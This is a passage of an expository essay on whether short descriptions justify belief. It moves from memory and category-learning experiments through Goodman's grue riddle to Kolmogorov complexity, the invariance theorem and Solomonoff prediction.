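The results changed when the familiar units had three words. In all three remaining experiments, people remembered single words better when the list also contained triples. In the last one, people recalled 55 percent of words in the correct position when a list had no triples, and 94 percent when six of its seven words belonged to triples. Much of that rise comes from the triples themselves, but people also recalled single words better, which suggests that a triple takes up less room in memory than three separate words.

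To explain why triples save room when pairs don't, Norris and colleagues suggest that recoding takes effort, since a person has to spot the chunk, convert it and convert it back at recall. With only two words, the saving may not be worth it. Earlier experiments support this explanation. Murray Glanzer and William Fleishman had people practise for nine days at reading rows of nine binary digits. Those who converted the digits to octal, as Smith had, did worst. People who practised another conversion for 28 sessions improved their recall by 50 percent when the digits came slowly, but by only 12 percent when they came four times as fast.

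Compression may itself use some working memory. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) describes a view in which part of working memory's capacity stores data and another part runs the compression. In the 2024 model, by contrast, all of L is available for codewords, and the agent can replace a hundred pixels with a one-digit codeword as easily as it can replace two.

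Triples mostly improved memory for the words that came after them, presumably because people had stored the earlier words before the triple saved any room. Norris and colleagues reproduced the results for recalled lists by treating a triple as a single item in a standard model of memory. But in one of the two experiments they simulated, the model fit just as well if a triple weakened the items after it by up to one and a half times as much as a single word did. The experiments therefore show that a triple takes up less room than three words, but they are too imprecise to settle whether its codeword is longer than a single word's.

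### Six ways to divide eight objects

A second way to estimate what is simple for people is to measure how quickly they learn a category. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published an experiment with eight objects that differed in shape, colour and size, each of which had two values, such as black or white for colour. People saw the objects one at a time, guessed which of two groups each belonged to and learned whether they were right. The groups always had four objects each.

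There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but only six types if it doesn't matter which dimension is which or how the values are labelled. A row of three pixels has the same structure, with eight pictures and 70 features that contain exactly four of them. The table gives a pixel example of each type. Its last two columns show how many times a definition has to mention a pixel, first if it can use only "and", "or" and "not", and then if it can also use "one or the other but not both".

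| Type | Example | Features of this type | Mentions with and, or, not | Mentions with the extra operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | the left pixel is white | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| II | the left and middle pixels match | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| III | the middle pixel is white if the left one is; otherwise the right one is | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | at least two pixels are white | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| V | the left pixel is white or both of the others are, but not all three | 24 | 6 | 3 |
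| VI | the number of white pixels is odd | 2 | 10 | 3 |

Shepard and his colleagues found Type I easiest to learn, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally Type VI. Robert Nosofsky and colleagues found the same order in 1994 with 120 students. But Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues reported in 2013 that Type II is often no easier than Type IV, unless the instructions encourage people to look for a rule.

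Jacob Feldman proposed an explanation in 2000. He defined the Boolean complexity of a category as the length of the shortest logical formula for it, counting each mention of a basic property. Take Type IV, and write L, M and R for "the left pixel is white", "the middle pixel is white" and "the right pixel is white". The obvious formula has six mentions:

(L and M) or (L and R) or (M and R)

The first two brackets both contain L, so one can combine them:

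(L and (M or R)) or (M and R)

This formula has five mentions, and no equivalent formula with these operations has fewer. Feldman measured how hard people found 41 types of category, many more than earlier researchers had tried, and reported that difficulty rises in proportion to Boolean complexity. In the 2024 model's terms, each formula is a feature's codeword, built from parts.

Feldman's figures for the six types were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the order Shepard and his colleagues had found. But Ronaldo Vigo pointed out in 2006 that Feldman's method of shortening formulas didn't always find the shortest one. With the correct figures, Type III is as simple as Type II, and Types III, IV and V are no longer equal. Boolean complexity still explains why Type I is easy and Type VI is hard, but not the order of the four types between them.

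### Which operations do people think with?

The last column of the table shows how much a type's simplicity depends on which operations count as basic. If "one or the other but not both" is as basic as "and", Type VI needs only three mentions and is simpler than Type IV. But people find Type VI much harder than Type IV, which suggests that the operation is less basic for them than "and" or "or", though it could still be available to them.

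Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman turned this kind of comparison into a method in 2016, in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*. They took several candidate description languages, each with its own basic operations, and modelled a learner who finds a rule more plausible the shorter it is in that language. As the learner sees more examples, it drops rules that fit them badly. A rule may be short in one language and long in another, so the choice of language changes which mistakes the model predicts and when. They compared these predictions with people's answers in large experiments covering 108 concepts. Some concepts concerned one object's own properties, while others depended on the rest of the set, such as being the only blue object.

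Languages with many logical operations, including ones for "all" and "some", predicted people's answers best. A language whose only operation is "not both" can express every rule that "and", "or" and "not" can, but its formulas are often long, and it predicted the answers worse. So people don't seem to use the smallest possible set of operations. The method can only rank the languages that researchers include, and its results also depend on the assumptions about how people learn.

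The choice of language for defining features matters in studies of learning, but not in studies of how efficiently people communicate. Suppose that all eight pictures are equally common and a word tells the listener whether a picture has a certain feature. For each of the six types, the word narrows eight pictures down to four, so it conveys exactly one bit. Mollica and colleagues measured the complexity of systems of grammatical markers in this way, by how much the markers reveal about the speaker's meaning. The calculation depends on how often people express each meaning and which meanings share a marker, but not on how anyone would define them, so rewriting the definitions in another language doesn't change the result. By this measure, Types I and VI are equally complex, although Type I is far easier to learn. To explain that difference, a theory has to assume something about what learners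 treat as basic.

### A code for every result

Features can exchange codewords without making a code less efficient, so an observer who is free to choose the code can explain any order of difficulty. For example, one efficient code gives each of the two Type VI features one digit and each of the six Type I features seven digits. If people had found Type VI easiest, that code would have explained this. Inferring codeword lengths from the results and then using them to explain the same results is circular.

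Even with accurate data, memory experiments of this kind can at most show how long codewords are relative to one another. If we doubled L and the length of every codeword, the agent could still hold exactly the same combinations of features, although the new code would no longer be efficient.

Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the code on one task and testing it on another. For example, they could estimate from memory experiments how much room each feature takes up, then predict how quickly the same people will learn rules that involve those features. The prediction could be wrong, because the code would not have been chosen to fit the second task. Piantadosi and his co-authors did part of this by fitting one language to many concepts at once and testing it on answers they had held back, but all of those answers came from the same kind of task.

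Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, started from a language that members of the same research group had developed to describe how people follow a dot moving around the corners of an octagon. The language has instructions for repeating, alternating and nesting patterns. In five experiments, people listened to or watched sequences made of two different items and tried to notice when a familiar sequence changed. They found sequences with longer descriptions more complex and were worse at noticing changes in them. Description length fitted the data better than six rival measures.

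This is better evidence than a fit to a single task, because the operations came from geometry and weren't invented for sounds. But it is evidence about a shared language, not about any one person's code. The model can explain why two people with the same facts see different things only if each person has their own code.

A test across tasks also assumes that a person's code stays the same between them. It may not, since some evidence suggests that people adapt quickly to what a task rewards. In *Humans learn generalizable representations through efficient coding* (2025), Zeming Fang and Chris Sims modelled learners who seek reward while keeping their internal representation of the situation as simple as they can. Such learners group together things that call for the same response and pick out the features that predict reward. In two experiments, this model matched how well people applied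 what they had learned to new cases, while standard models of learning from reward did not. Fang and Sims measure simplicity by how much information a representation keeps about the situation, so their results don't assign a length to any particular feature. If people do change their codes this quickly, a failed prediction on the second task could mean either that the estimated code was wrong or that it was right but the person had stopped using it.

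## If any feature can have a short codeword, is simplicity a reason to believe?

A short codeword makes a feature easier to think about, but nothing in the 2024 model links codeword length to how likely the feature is to apply. In the two-pixel region, "at least one pixel is white" applies to three of the four possible pictures, whether its codeword has one digit or three.

Akerlof and colleagues define a narrative as a feature of the whole picture, and they expect people to favour simple narratives because these take up little working memory. They do not claim that simple features are more likely to apply, and they add that people may adopt a simple narrative that is wrong over a complex one that is right. One of their examples of a simple narrative is Ronald Reagan's line that government is the problem, not the solution. They also discuss Brandolini's law, a programmer's remark that refuting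 nonsense takes far more energy than producing it, and explain it by saying that people sometimes have no short codeword for the truth.

### Two agents and one white pixel

This example uses the 2024 rules but is not from their paper. Two agents look at a two-pixel picture. They can see that the first pixel is white, but the second is hidden. Each agent has a working memory of L = 2 units and accepts a candidate if its fit with the facts in mind is at least 1/2. The picture could be white-white or white-black, so each of these candidates has a fit of 1/2. The known fact takes up one unit, leaving one for the candidate.

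| | Length of "white, white" | Length of "white, black" | What the agent concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 3 | white, white |
| Agent B | 3 | 1 | white, black |

Both codes can be efficient. Each agent can consider only the candidate for which it has a short codeword, so the two agents draw opposite conclusions from the same fact, and one of them is wrong even though both followed the rules.

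The example assumes that the agents only test features of the whole pair. If they tested the second pixel by itself, either agent could accept either colour, since "white" and "black" each have one digit and a fit of 1/2. The new measure of fit in the July 2026 version rules this out, because it gives a colour for the hidden pixel a fit of 0, while both candidates for the pair still have 1/2. But candidates no longer take up room in that version, so the agents are sure to disagree only if each lacks a concept for the other's conclusion.

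A threshold of 1/2 is also lenient. Above 1/2, two incompatible candidates can't both pass against the same facts, because their fits add up to at most 1. Two agents can still accept incompatible candidates if they test them against different facts. Suppose a row of three pixels is white, hidden and black, and the threshold is 3/4. Agent A has a one-digit codeword for "most pixels are white" and tests it against the white pixel. Agent B has one for "most pixels are black" and tests it against the black pixel. Both candidates have a fit of 3/4, so both agents accept. With L = 3, each agent could have loaded both visible pixels, which would have lowered the fit to 1/2.

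The model gives no reason to turn codeword lengths into probabilities, for example by halving a feature's probability for each extra digit. Under that rule, agent A would consider white-white four times as probable as white-black, and agent B would consider it a quarter as probable. In the July version, Akerlof and colleagues state that their agent has no priors, meaning probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence.

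We have a general reason to expect very complex hypotheses to be improbable. If there are infinitely many rival hypotheses, at most a hundred of them can have a probability of 1 percent or more, since the total can't exceed 1. So in any code, all hypotheses with codewords beyond some length must be improbable. But this is as true of agent B's code as of agent A's, and it doesn't settle which of two particular hypotheses is more probable.

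### Green and grue

The two agents' disagreement is an example of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction. In his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, he asked what we may conclude if every emerald examined so far is green. He defined an object as grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. All the emeralds examined so far are therefore grue as well as green. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same observations, but they imply different colors for every emerald first examined after *t*.

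Whether a definition has to mention a time depends on which words a person starts with. The time in its definition can make "grue" seem contrived. But someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" is defined like "grue" with the colours exchanged, would need to mention a time to define "green".

| Starting from green and blue | Starting from grue and bleen |
|---|---|
| grue: green if examined before *t*, otherwise blue | green: grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen |
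| bleen: blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green | blue: bleen if examined before *t*, otherwise grue |

We can do the same with pixels by calling a pixel "whack" if it is white and comes first, or black and comes second. The picture white-black is then "both whack", while white-white needs a longer description. Agent B's short codeword for white-black looks odd in English but would look natural in a language with the word "whack".

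Because the definitions are symmetrical, any evidence that favours green seems to favour grue equally. Norton (2003) argues in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that this reliance on symmetry undermines Goodman's claim to have found a new problem. The older problem, that a pattern can continue in many ways, doesn't depend on symmetry.

Probability theory shows what it would take to prefer green. Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, points out that both generalisations imply that the emeralds examined before *t* are green. If a hypothesis H implies the evidence E, Bayes' theorem reduces to

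P(H given E) = P(H) ÷ P(E).

Suppose that "all green" starts with a probability of 4 percent, "all grue" with 1 percent and the evidence with 10 percent. After the observations, the two hypotheses have probabilities of 40 and 10 percent, so "all green" is still four times as probable as "all grue". Observing a million more green emeralds before *t* would not change that ratio, so the preference for green must come from the initial probabilities.

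Predicting the next emerald is a different problem. Sober imagines an urn filled with a thousand balls from a source that is half red and half green. Someone draws 250 balls, and all of them are green. It is now more probable that every ball in the urn is green, but the next ball still has a probability of 1/2 of being green, because each ball's colour is independent of the others. (Sober puts each ball back after drawing it, which spoils the example slightly, because the same ball can come up twice. The example is exact if the balls stay out.)

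Past emeralds make it more probable that the next one is green only if the two are positively correlated. Even that may not be enough to make green the better bet. Let *p* be the initial probability of the past observations, *q* the initial probability that the next emerald is green, and *c* the covariance, which is the probability of both together minus *pq*. The next emerald is more likely than not to be green only if

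*c* > *p*(1 − 2*q*) ÷ 2.

For example, if *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.05, the observations raise the probability of green from 20 to 30 percent, which is still below half.

The 2024 measure of fit treats a picture like Sober's urn. It counts every possible picture equally, so however many white pixels the agent has seen, the next pixel is white in exactly half of the pictures that match what it has seen. Fit therefore had to be tied in the two-agent example, and only the codes could break the tie.

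Sober concludes that preferring green always requires an assumption about the world that goes beyond past observations, such as the assumption that emeralds share a physical structure that determines their colour. He argues that once someone has stated an assumption like this, calling green simpler adds nothing.

### Straight lines and one-symbol theories

Scientists usually draw the simplest curve through a few measurements, but which curve is simplest can depend on the variables used to describe the same quantities. *Gruesome Simplicity* (Priest, 1976) is the classic statement of this problem.

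Suppose a patch of bacteria covers 1 square millimetre at noon and 2 square millimetres at 1 pm. One observer plots the area, and a straight line through the two points predicts 3 square millimetres at 2 pm. Another observer plots the number of times the patch has doubled, which is 0 at noon and 1 at 1 pm. A straight line through those points predicts 2 doublings by 2 pm, or 4 square millimetres. Both observers have drawn the simplest curve through their points, and neither variable is contrived.

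A third measurement would rule out at least one of these lines, but no finite number of measurements removes the problem. Suppose that a quantity *y* is 0, 1 and 2 at times *x* = 0, 1 and 2, and define

*z* = *y* − *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2).

The subtracted term is zero at all three times, so *y* and *z* have the same values there. The line *y* = *x* predicts that *y* will be 3 at time 3, while the line *z* = *x* predicts that *z* will be 3, which makes *y* equal to 9. An observer who starts with *z* has to define *y* by adding the same awkward term. In *Simplicity*, Maxwell (2000) states the general problem for scientific theories, which is that a change of terminology can always make a simple theory complex, or a complex one simple.

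The most extreme redescription reduces a whole theory to one symbol. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) considers someone who introduces a symbol, Ξ, and writes all of a theory's assumptions as Ξ = 0. For example, if the theory consists of the laws *a* = *b* and *c* = *d*, they can define Ξ as (*a* − *b*)² + (*c* − *d*)². Squares are never negative, so Ξ is zero only if both laws hold. This works for any number of such laws. Scorzato credits Richard Feynman, among others, with noticing the trick, and considers it a reformulation of Goodman's riddle.

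In the 2024 model, an efficient code can give any theory the codeword 0, because the set of pictures consistent with the theory is a feature like any other. Minimum description length, unlike that model, also counts the length of the codeword's definition, but that length depends on which terms the agent already has.

To solve this, Scorzato restricts those terms to things people can measure directly. Suppose someone measures the colour of a newly found emerald close to *t*, with a clock that may be a minute off. The result is a single range of wavelengths and times when described in terms of green and blue, but in terms of grue and bleen it splits into two separate possibilities, grue before *t* or bleen after it. Scorzato holds that a single direct measurement never has a split result, so people don't measure grue directly. A theory about grue must therefore include a definition in terms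 of colour and time, which makes it longer.

This distinguishes green from grue, but it doesn't show that a theory about green is more likely to be true. Scorzato doesn't try to show that, because he thinks demanding a guarantee of future success reopens the older problem of induction, which we can't expect to solve. He aims instead to describe how scientists choose theories. In an earlier work, *On The Role Of Simplicity In Science* (2012), he conceded that requiring a link to measurable concepts does not rule out "all emeralds are grue". Direct measurement doesn't settle the two-agent example either, because both agents observe plain white and black, with a one-digit codeword for each, and still disagree about the pair.

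### Does it help that people have always said "green"?

Goodman answered that some predicates are entrenched, meaning that people have often used them in generalisations and predictions. If two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one whose predicates are better entrenched. "Green" has a long history of such use and "grue" has almost none.

A code that minimises expected length gives shorter codewords to the features the agent has used most. Preferring green because it has a short codeword in such a code is close to preferring it because it is entrenched.

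Both preferences presuppose that the predicates people have used will keep working. Sober objects that entrenchment only describes past events, and he doesn't see why people's use of a word should be evidence about emeralds. Appealing to the past success of "green" doesn't answer this objection, because if people had predicted that each new emerald would be grue, they would have been right every time too.

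Some philosophers reply that the riddle asks us to describe how people make inferences, not to justify them. Sober doubts that entrenchment succeeds even as a description, since it isn't obvious that people find a hypothesis less plausible just because its predicates are unfamiliar. Brian Skyrms is more sympathetic to Goodman. He thinks we should decide which predicates to trust now based on which ones we trusted before and how the resulting predictions turned out. This is circular, but he considers the circle harmless and doubts that any theory could do better.

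Skyrms's procedure lets people learn from failed predictions, but they still have to start from some judgements, and agents A and B would start from different ones. Each would use its own short codewords most, so each would find that its own habits were the entrenched ones.

### Has evolution already chosen the right code?

Perhaps our ancestors' survival shows that our codes suit the world. *The New Riddle of Induction*, a forum essay, makes this argument about colour vision. Animals that live among delicious blue berries and poisonous green ones do best if they see a given wavelength as the same colour every time. A mechanism that switched colours at time *t* would need an extra part, which natural selection would not have favoured. The essay concludes that human colour vision probably ignores the date, which would make green the stable category and grue the artificial one. It describes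 this as a kind of entrenchment over evolutionary history.

Natural selection works only on what has already happened. An animal whose vision will switch at a future time *t* has so far eaten the same berries as its rivals and left as many offspring, so selection can't have removed it for mistakes it hasn't made yet. A better argument is that selection could have removed it because an internal clock takes energy to build and run. But we know this from past observations of animals, and to rely on them we have to assume that biology will not change at *t*.

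One commenter similarly called the essay's argument circular, because people learned about evolution by induction in human languages. The author replied that evolution was a premise of the argument, not its conclusion. That means the argument isn't formally circular, but someone who doubts induction from "green" has no reason to accept the premise.

Another commenter objected that the essay assumes lawlike regularities, when the riddle is how to recognise them. Even if our eyes ignore the date, this only shows that we use "green" for a fixed range of wavelengths, not that the emeralds we find after *t* will reflect those wavelengths.

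Human perception may also make simple hypotheses look more successful than they are. The philosopher Quine thought that perception and the criteria used in experiments are both biased towards simplicity, which would help explain why preferring simple hypotheses works. But he thought this explained too little, because experiments can often confirm a complex hypothesis as easily as a simple one.

### Will later evidence correct a bad code?

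In the two-agent example, if the second pixel turns out to be white, agent B can test "white, black" against that pixel, find a fit of zero and drop it. Agent B still can't adopt "white, white" as a single feature, because that feature has a three-digit codeword, but it knows the colour of each pixel and no longer believes anything false.

An agent doesn't always recover so easily. In the 2024 proof of path dependence, the agent already knows enough to refute its belief but never finds the mistake, because it can't hold all the relevant facts in mind at once. So relying on later evidence assumes that the agent has enough working memory to use it.

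Even an agent with unlimited memory can't tell from observations made before *t* whether emeralds are green or grue. If new emeralds are still green when *t* arrives, the agent can switch to a version of grue with a later date. If it always expects the change to come with the next emerald, it will be wrong every time. Each observation refutes one hypothesis but doesn't change the agent's preference for hypotheses of that kind.

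Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, calls the textbook explanations of how simplicity helps us find the truth "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". He proposes instead that preferring simplicity limits how many times an investigator changes their mind before reaching the truth. This would be a reason to prefer simple theories even if they are no more likely to be true.

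Counting changes of mind can favour green over grue for emeralds, but only given an assumption about which changes are possible. Suppose newly found emeralds can switch between green and blue at most once. Someone who expects green until a blue emerald turns up will change their mind at most once. Someone who starts with grue may have to change their mind twice, first when emeralds stay green at *t* and again if they later turn blue. If emeralds can instead switch between grue and bleen at most once, the person who starts with grue changes their mind at most once, and the person who starts with green may have to do so twice.

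### What a well-fitted code can justify

A short codeword can still be evidence if we know how the agent got it. Suppose agents A and B learned their codes at different factories that make two-pixel boards, and each gave short codewords to the boards it saw most often. At A's factory, half the boards are white-white and an eighth are white-black. At B's factory, these two proportions are swapped.

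If A sees a white first pixel on a new board from its own factory, the probability that the second is also white is

1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/8) = 0.8.

Agent B is just as likely to be right about white-black at its own factory. Both agents can therefore trust their short codewords at their own factories, but they would be right only a fifth of the time if they swapped. The codeword is evidence here because its length reflects how often the board has appeared. A short codeword assigned for another reason, such as a rare feature's importance to the agent's task, would not support the same inference.

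This justification assumes that the next board comes from the same source as the earlier ones. In everyday life, we often have good reason to believe this because we know something about the source. But the riddle comes up again if we ask what it means for a source to stay the same.

A's factory could use either of two codes. In the first, the codeword 0 always means white-white and 110 always means white-black. In the second, these two codewords swap meanings at time *t*. Before *t*, the two codes use the same string for every board, and both average 1.75 digits per board.

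| | Average before *t* | After *t*, if the factory carries on as before | After *t*, if white-white and white-black exchange frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with fixed meanings | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Code whose meanings switch at *t* | 1.75 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

The second code plays the role of grue in this example, and it fits the past as well as the first. Both codes have the same average codeword length on the boards recorded before *t*, however many there are, so an agent couldn't use that average to choose between them. Knowing that the machine that makes the boards has no timer would be a reason to prefer the first code, but that reason comes from knowledge about the factory rather than from codeword length.

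## How far can two description languages disagree about simplicity?

The factory's two codes tied because average codeword length leaves out the information needed to state what the codewords mean. Algorithmic information theory includes this information in its measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. The program has to contain everything the computer needs to produce it. That length still depends on the programming language, but a theorem limits how much it can differ between languages.

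### Programs as descriptions

Write U(*p*) for what a computer U prints when it runs *p*, a program in binary digits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is then

K_U(*x*) = the length of the shortest *p* for which U(*p*) = *x*.

A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. A million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the flips themselves. There are few short binary strings, which limits the number of short programs just as it limits the number of short codewords. Only 2^(*n*−10) − 1 programs have fewer than *n* − 10 digits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of *n* digits can have a program that short.

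To measure a feature this way, we can write it as a row of answers, one digit for each possible picture. "The top left pixel is white" has a short program because its answers follow a simple rule. A set of pictures picked at random almost certainly has no program much shorter than the row.

The computer U has to be universal. This means that for any computer V there is a fixed string *v* that makes U behave like V, so that U(*vp*) = V(*p*) for every program *p*. The string *v* is a translator, which programmers would call an interpreter. The invariance theorem follows in three steps:

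1. Let *p* be the shortest program for *x* on V. Its length is K_V(*x*).
2. Since U(*vp*) = V(*p*) = *x*, the string *vp* is a program for *x* on U.
3. Therefore K_U(*x*) ≤ K_V(*x*) + |*v*|, where |*v*| is the length of the translator.

If V is also universal, it has a translator *u* for programs written for U, and the same steps give K_V(*x*) ≤ K_U(*x*) + |*u*|. Neither translator depends on *x*, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant, the length of the longer translator.

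Suppose both translators are 1,000 digits long. A string with a complexity of a million in one language then has a complexity between 999,000 and 1,001,000 in the other. The languages can rank two strings in opposite orders only if the strings' complexities differ by less than |*u*| + |*v*|, or 2,000 digits. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out opposite rankings for strings with complexities of 50 and 500.

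### Defining green once

Goodman's riddle depended on someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" and needs a long phrase for "green". This person needs the phrase only once, to define "green" as grue before *t* and bleen afterwards. After doing the same for "blue", they can use the new words.

Suppose the words "green" and "blue" take five digits each, and the phrases that define them take sixty each. A theory that mentions green and blue a thousand times takes 5,000 digits for someone who starts with those words. Someone who starts without them would need 60,000 digits to spell out the phrase every time, or 5,130 if they defined both words at the start.

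Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, makes this reply and compares "grue" to an awkward programming language. The language can't multiply, but it has the function

F(*x*, *y*) = 17*x* − *y* − *x*² + 2*xy*.

A sensible programmer would define multiplication from F and then use multiplication instead of F. One definition is *xy* = (F(2*x*, *x* + *y*) − 33*x* + *y*) ÷ 4.

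Aaronson suggests looking at how fast descriptions grow as a learning problem gets larger. He measures the problem's size by *n*, the number of digits needed to specify one possible observation. A change of vocabulary may make every description ten times as long, or add a fixed number of digits, but it will hardly ever turn slow growth into exponential growth. He therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", which matters less as problems become more complicated.

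He makes an exception for languages that differ in what they can express. One example is the feature "the number of white pixels is odd". A language with the operation "one or the other but not both" can express it by mentioning each pixel once. Another language might allow only a list of cases joined by "or", where each case is a list of pixel colours joined by "and". For ten pixels, this takes 512 cases with ten mentions each, or 5,120 mentions in all. For twenty pixels, it takes more than ten million. The second language has no way to introduce definitions that would shorten the description.

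Aaronson also concedes that the choice of words could matter for the emeralds themselves, and the theorem shows why. Let *d* be the length of the definitions that lead from one pair of words to the other. "All emeralds are grue" is about *d* digits longer than "all emeralds are green" for an English speaker, and about *d* digits shorter for someone who starts with "grue". The translators are these same definitions, so the theorem excludes a reversal only if the gap is larger than 2*d*, and here it is about *d*. If each extra digit halves a hypothesis's probability and *d* is 20, the English speaker prefers green by about a million to one, and the other speaker prefers grue by the same odds.

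### How large can the constant be?

Two description languages can disagree by any amount. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with an ordinary universal computer, U_nice, and a string *s* of a million coin flips. He defines a second computer, U_bad, which prints *s* when its program is 0. If the program begins with 1, U_bad removes the 1 and runs the rest as U_nice would.

| | Digits needed to print *s* | Digits needed to imitate the other computer |
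|---|---|---|
| U_nice | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| U_bad | 1 | 1 |

U_bad is universal and adds at most one digit to the length of any string's shortest description. Yet it makes one particular random string as simple as a string can be.

Changing the language can also reverse which of two objects is simpler. Suppose the shortest program for *x* has five digits on U and the shortest for *y* has 500. Suppose also that V prints *y* when its program is 0, and runs any program for U that comes after a thousand 1s. Then *y* takes one digit on V and *x* takes 1,005. V is still universal, because adding the thousand 1s translates any program for U into one for V. With more special programs, the same method can put any finite list of objects in any order.

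Muhlstein (2020) concludes in *The Relativity of Induction* that, for any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, each hypothesis is the simplest in some universal language. This is compatible with the standard result that enough data will correct the bias of any language chosen beforehand. The amount of data needed depends on the language, so for any given finite data, some language has a bias too strong for them to correct.

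Aaronson's limit is of little use for descriptions as short as people's. In the experiments on learning categories, the longest formula for any of the six types mentioned properties ten times in total. Even a translator of a few hundred digits could be longer than every description the learner compares, and the theorem would then allow a second language to rank the categories by simplicity in any order.

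### Codes that are only tables

The theorem is even less useful for the 2024 model of Akerlof, Holden and Li, where a code is an arbitrary table and the resources the agent needs to store and consult it are not counted.

In the two-pixel region, an efficient code has codewords of one to three digits, so two agents' codeword lengths for a feature can differ by at most two digits. This limit is a constant, but it allows every possible disagreement. The same reasoning gives limits of 14 digits for a two-by-two region and 33,554,430 digits for a five-by-five grid.

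A translator between two such tables would usually be longer than any codeword in them. For the two-pixel region, specifying how one efficient code rearranges another takes up to 37 digits, while the longest codeword has three. For a two-by-two region, it takes up to about 954,000 digits, while the longest codeword has fifteen.

The disagreement can also grow with the size of the region. One agent could list the features of each region and assign codewords from shortest to longest, while another agent could do the same with the list reversed. In a region of *N* pixels, the first feature on the original list would have a one-digit codeword for one agent and a codeword of 2^*N* − 1 digits for the other. A simple rule connects the two codes, but neither agent can put a translator in front of the other's codeword, because codewords aren't programs. The combined string would already stand for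 something else or for nothing.

The theorem would apply if the agents had to define each feature in a universal language. Suppose their translators had at most a million digits. All but a tiny fraction of the features of a five-by-five grid have a shortest definition of more than 32 million digits in the first agent's language, and so of more than 31 million in the second's. The agents would agree that almost every feature is extremely complex. They could still disagree about the few features with short definitions, which are the only ones either could think about.

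### Is any language more natural than the rest?

If some language were the right one, the size of the constant wouldn't matter. Muhlstein argues that no language is simpler than all the others, because each needs a translator for every other language but not for itself. But a translator can be much longer in one direction than in the other. U_bad can imitate U_nice with one digit, while U_nice needs a million digits to imitate U_bad. Müller tried to use this difference to find out which computers are natural.

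After reading one digit of its program, a universal computer in effect becomes another computer, which reads the remaining digits. At least one of the two possible digits turns it into a universal one. Müller considers a random walk among universal computers in which coin flips supply the digits. The walk should seldom get from U_nice to U_bad, because that takes a million particular digits. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each computer, these shares could serve as weights, and the weighted average over all the computers would give each string a probability that didn't depend on any one machine.

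Müller proved that no such stable shares exist. His proof uses an infinite series of universal computers. The *i*-th computer reads *i* digits and turns into an ordinary universal computer if they are all 0. Otherwise it turns into the next computer in the series. The chance of moving on is 1/2 at the first computer, 3/4 at the second and 7/8 at the third. The product of all these chances is about 0.29, so the walk has at least that probability of following the series forever and never coming back.

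The method does work for some smaller sets of computers. In one of them, a particular string of digits resets every computer to the same universal machine, but someone has to choose the string and the machine. Müller also showed that a set that works is never the only one. If every computer in it relabels its outputs by the same fixed computable rule, the new set works equally well, and each string may end up with the probability that another string had before.

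He compares this to renaming the objects that the strings describe, and concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence must fail. His theorems cover only his own method. The wider conclusion assumes that all ways of naming objects are equally good. Someone like Scorzato, who gives special status to what people can measure directly, would reject that assumption.

### Does evidence remove the bias?

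The choice of description language may not matter if evidence can correct for it. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method for predicting any sequence of binary digits. It assigns each sequence the probability that a universal computer would print it when running a program generated by coin flips. A program of length ℓ contributes 2^(−ℓ) to that probability, so sequences with short programs are more probable. The method predicts the next digit by comparing the probabilities of the sequence continuing with 0 and with 1.

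Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if some program generates a sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. By the invariance theorem, changing the language therefore changes this limit only by a constant.

The limit rules out an agent who always expects the next emerald to be blue and never learns. Even in a language with "grue" and "bleen", Solomonoff's method makes only finitely many mistakes if emeralds stay green. It can't go on favouring later and later switching dates, because the probabilities of all the dates can't add up to more than 1. But if the translator has a million digits, the guarantee may allow a million mistakes or more.

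Some writers argue that Solomonoff's method justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, because the method prefers simplicity and is reliable. Sterkenburg (2016) rejects this argument in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*. He shows that the method's apparent preference for simplicity is an assumption about the source of the data, namely that an algorithm can at least approximate the source's probabilities ever more closely from below. The proof of reliability relies on this assumption, so it can't justify it.

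A more general method shows how little simplicity contributes. It takes any list of hypotheses, gives each a positive weight so that the weights add up to 1, and predicts with the weighted average. The loss on each digit is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability predicted for the digit that came up. If hypothesis *i* has weight *wᵢ*, the average gives any data at least *wᵢ* times the probability that hypothesis *i* gives them. The average's total loss therefore exceeds that of hypothesis *i* by at most log₂(1/*wᵢ*), the ideal codeword length for that weight.

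If a hypothesis has a weight of 1/2, the agent needs at most one more binary digit to encode the data than it would using that hypothesis alone, however long the data. If the weight is 2^(−20), it needs at most twenty more. The agent could give the large weight to grue and the small one to green and would still learn the truth in the end. Each hypothesis needs a codeword for this to work, but the simple hypotheses don't need the short ones.

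All this assumes that the agent can carry out the method. The main obstacle, according to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), is the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument that no computable prediction method can learn every computable sequence. For any computable method, we can build a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a next digit to which the method gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the method is.

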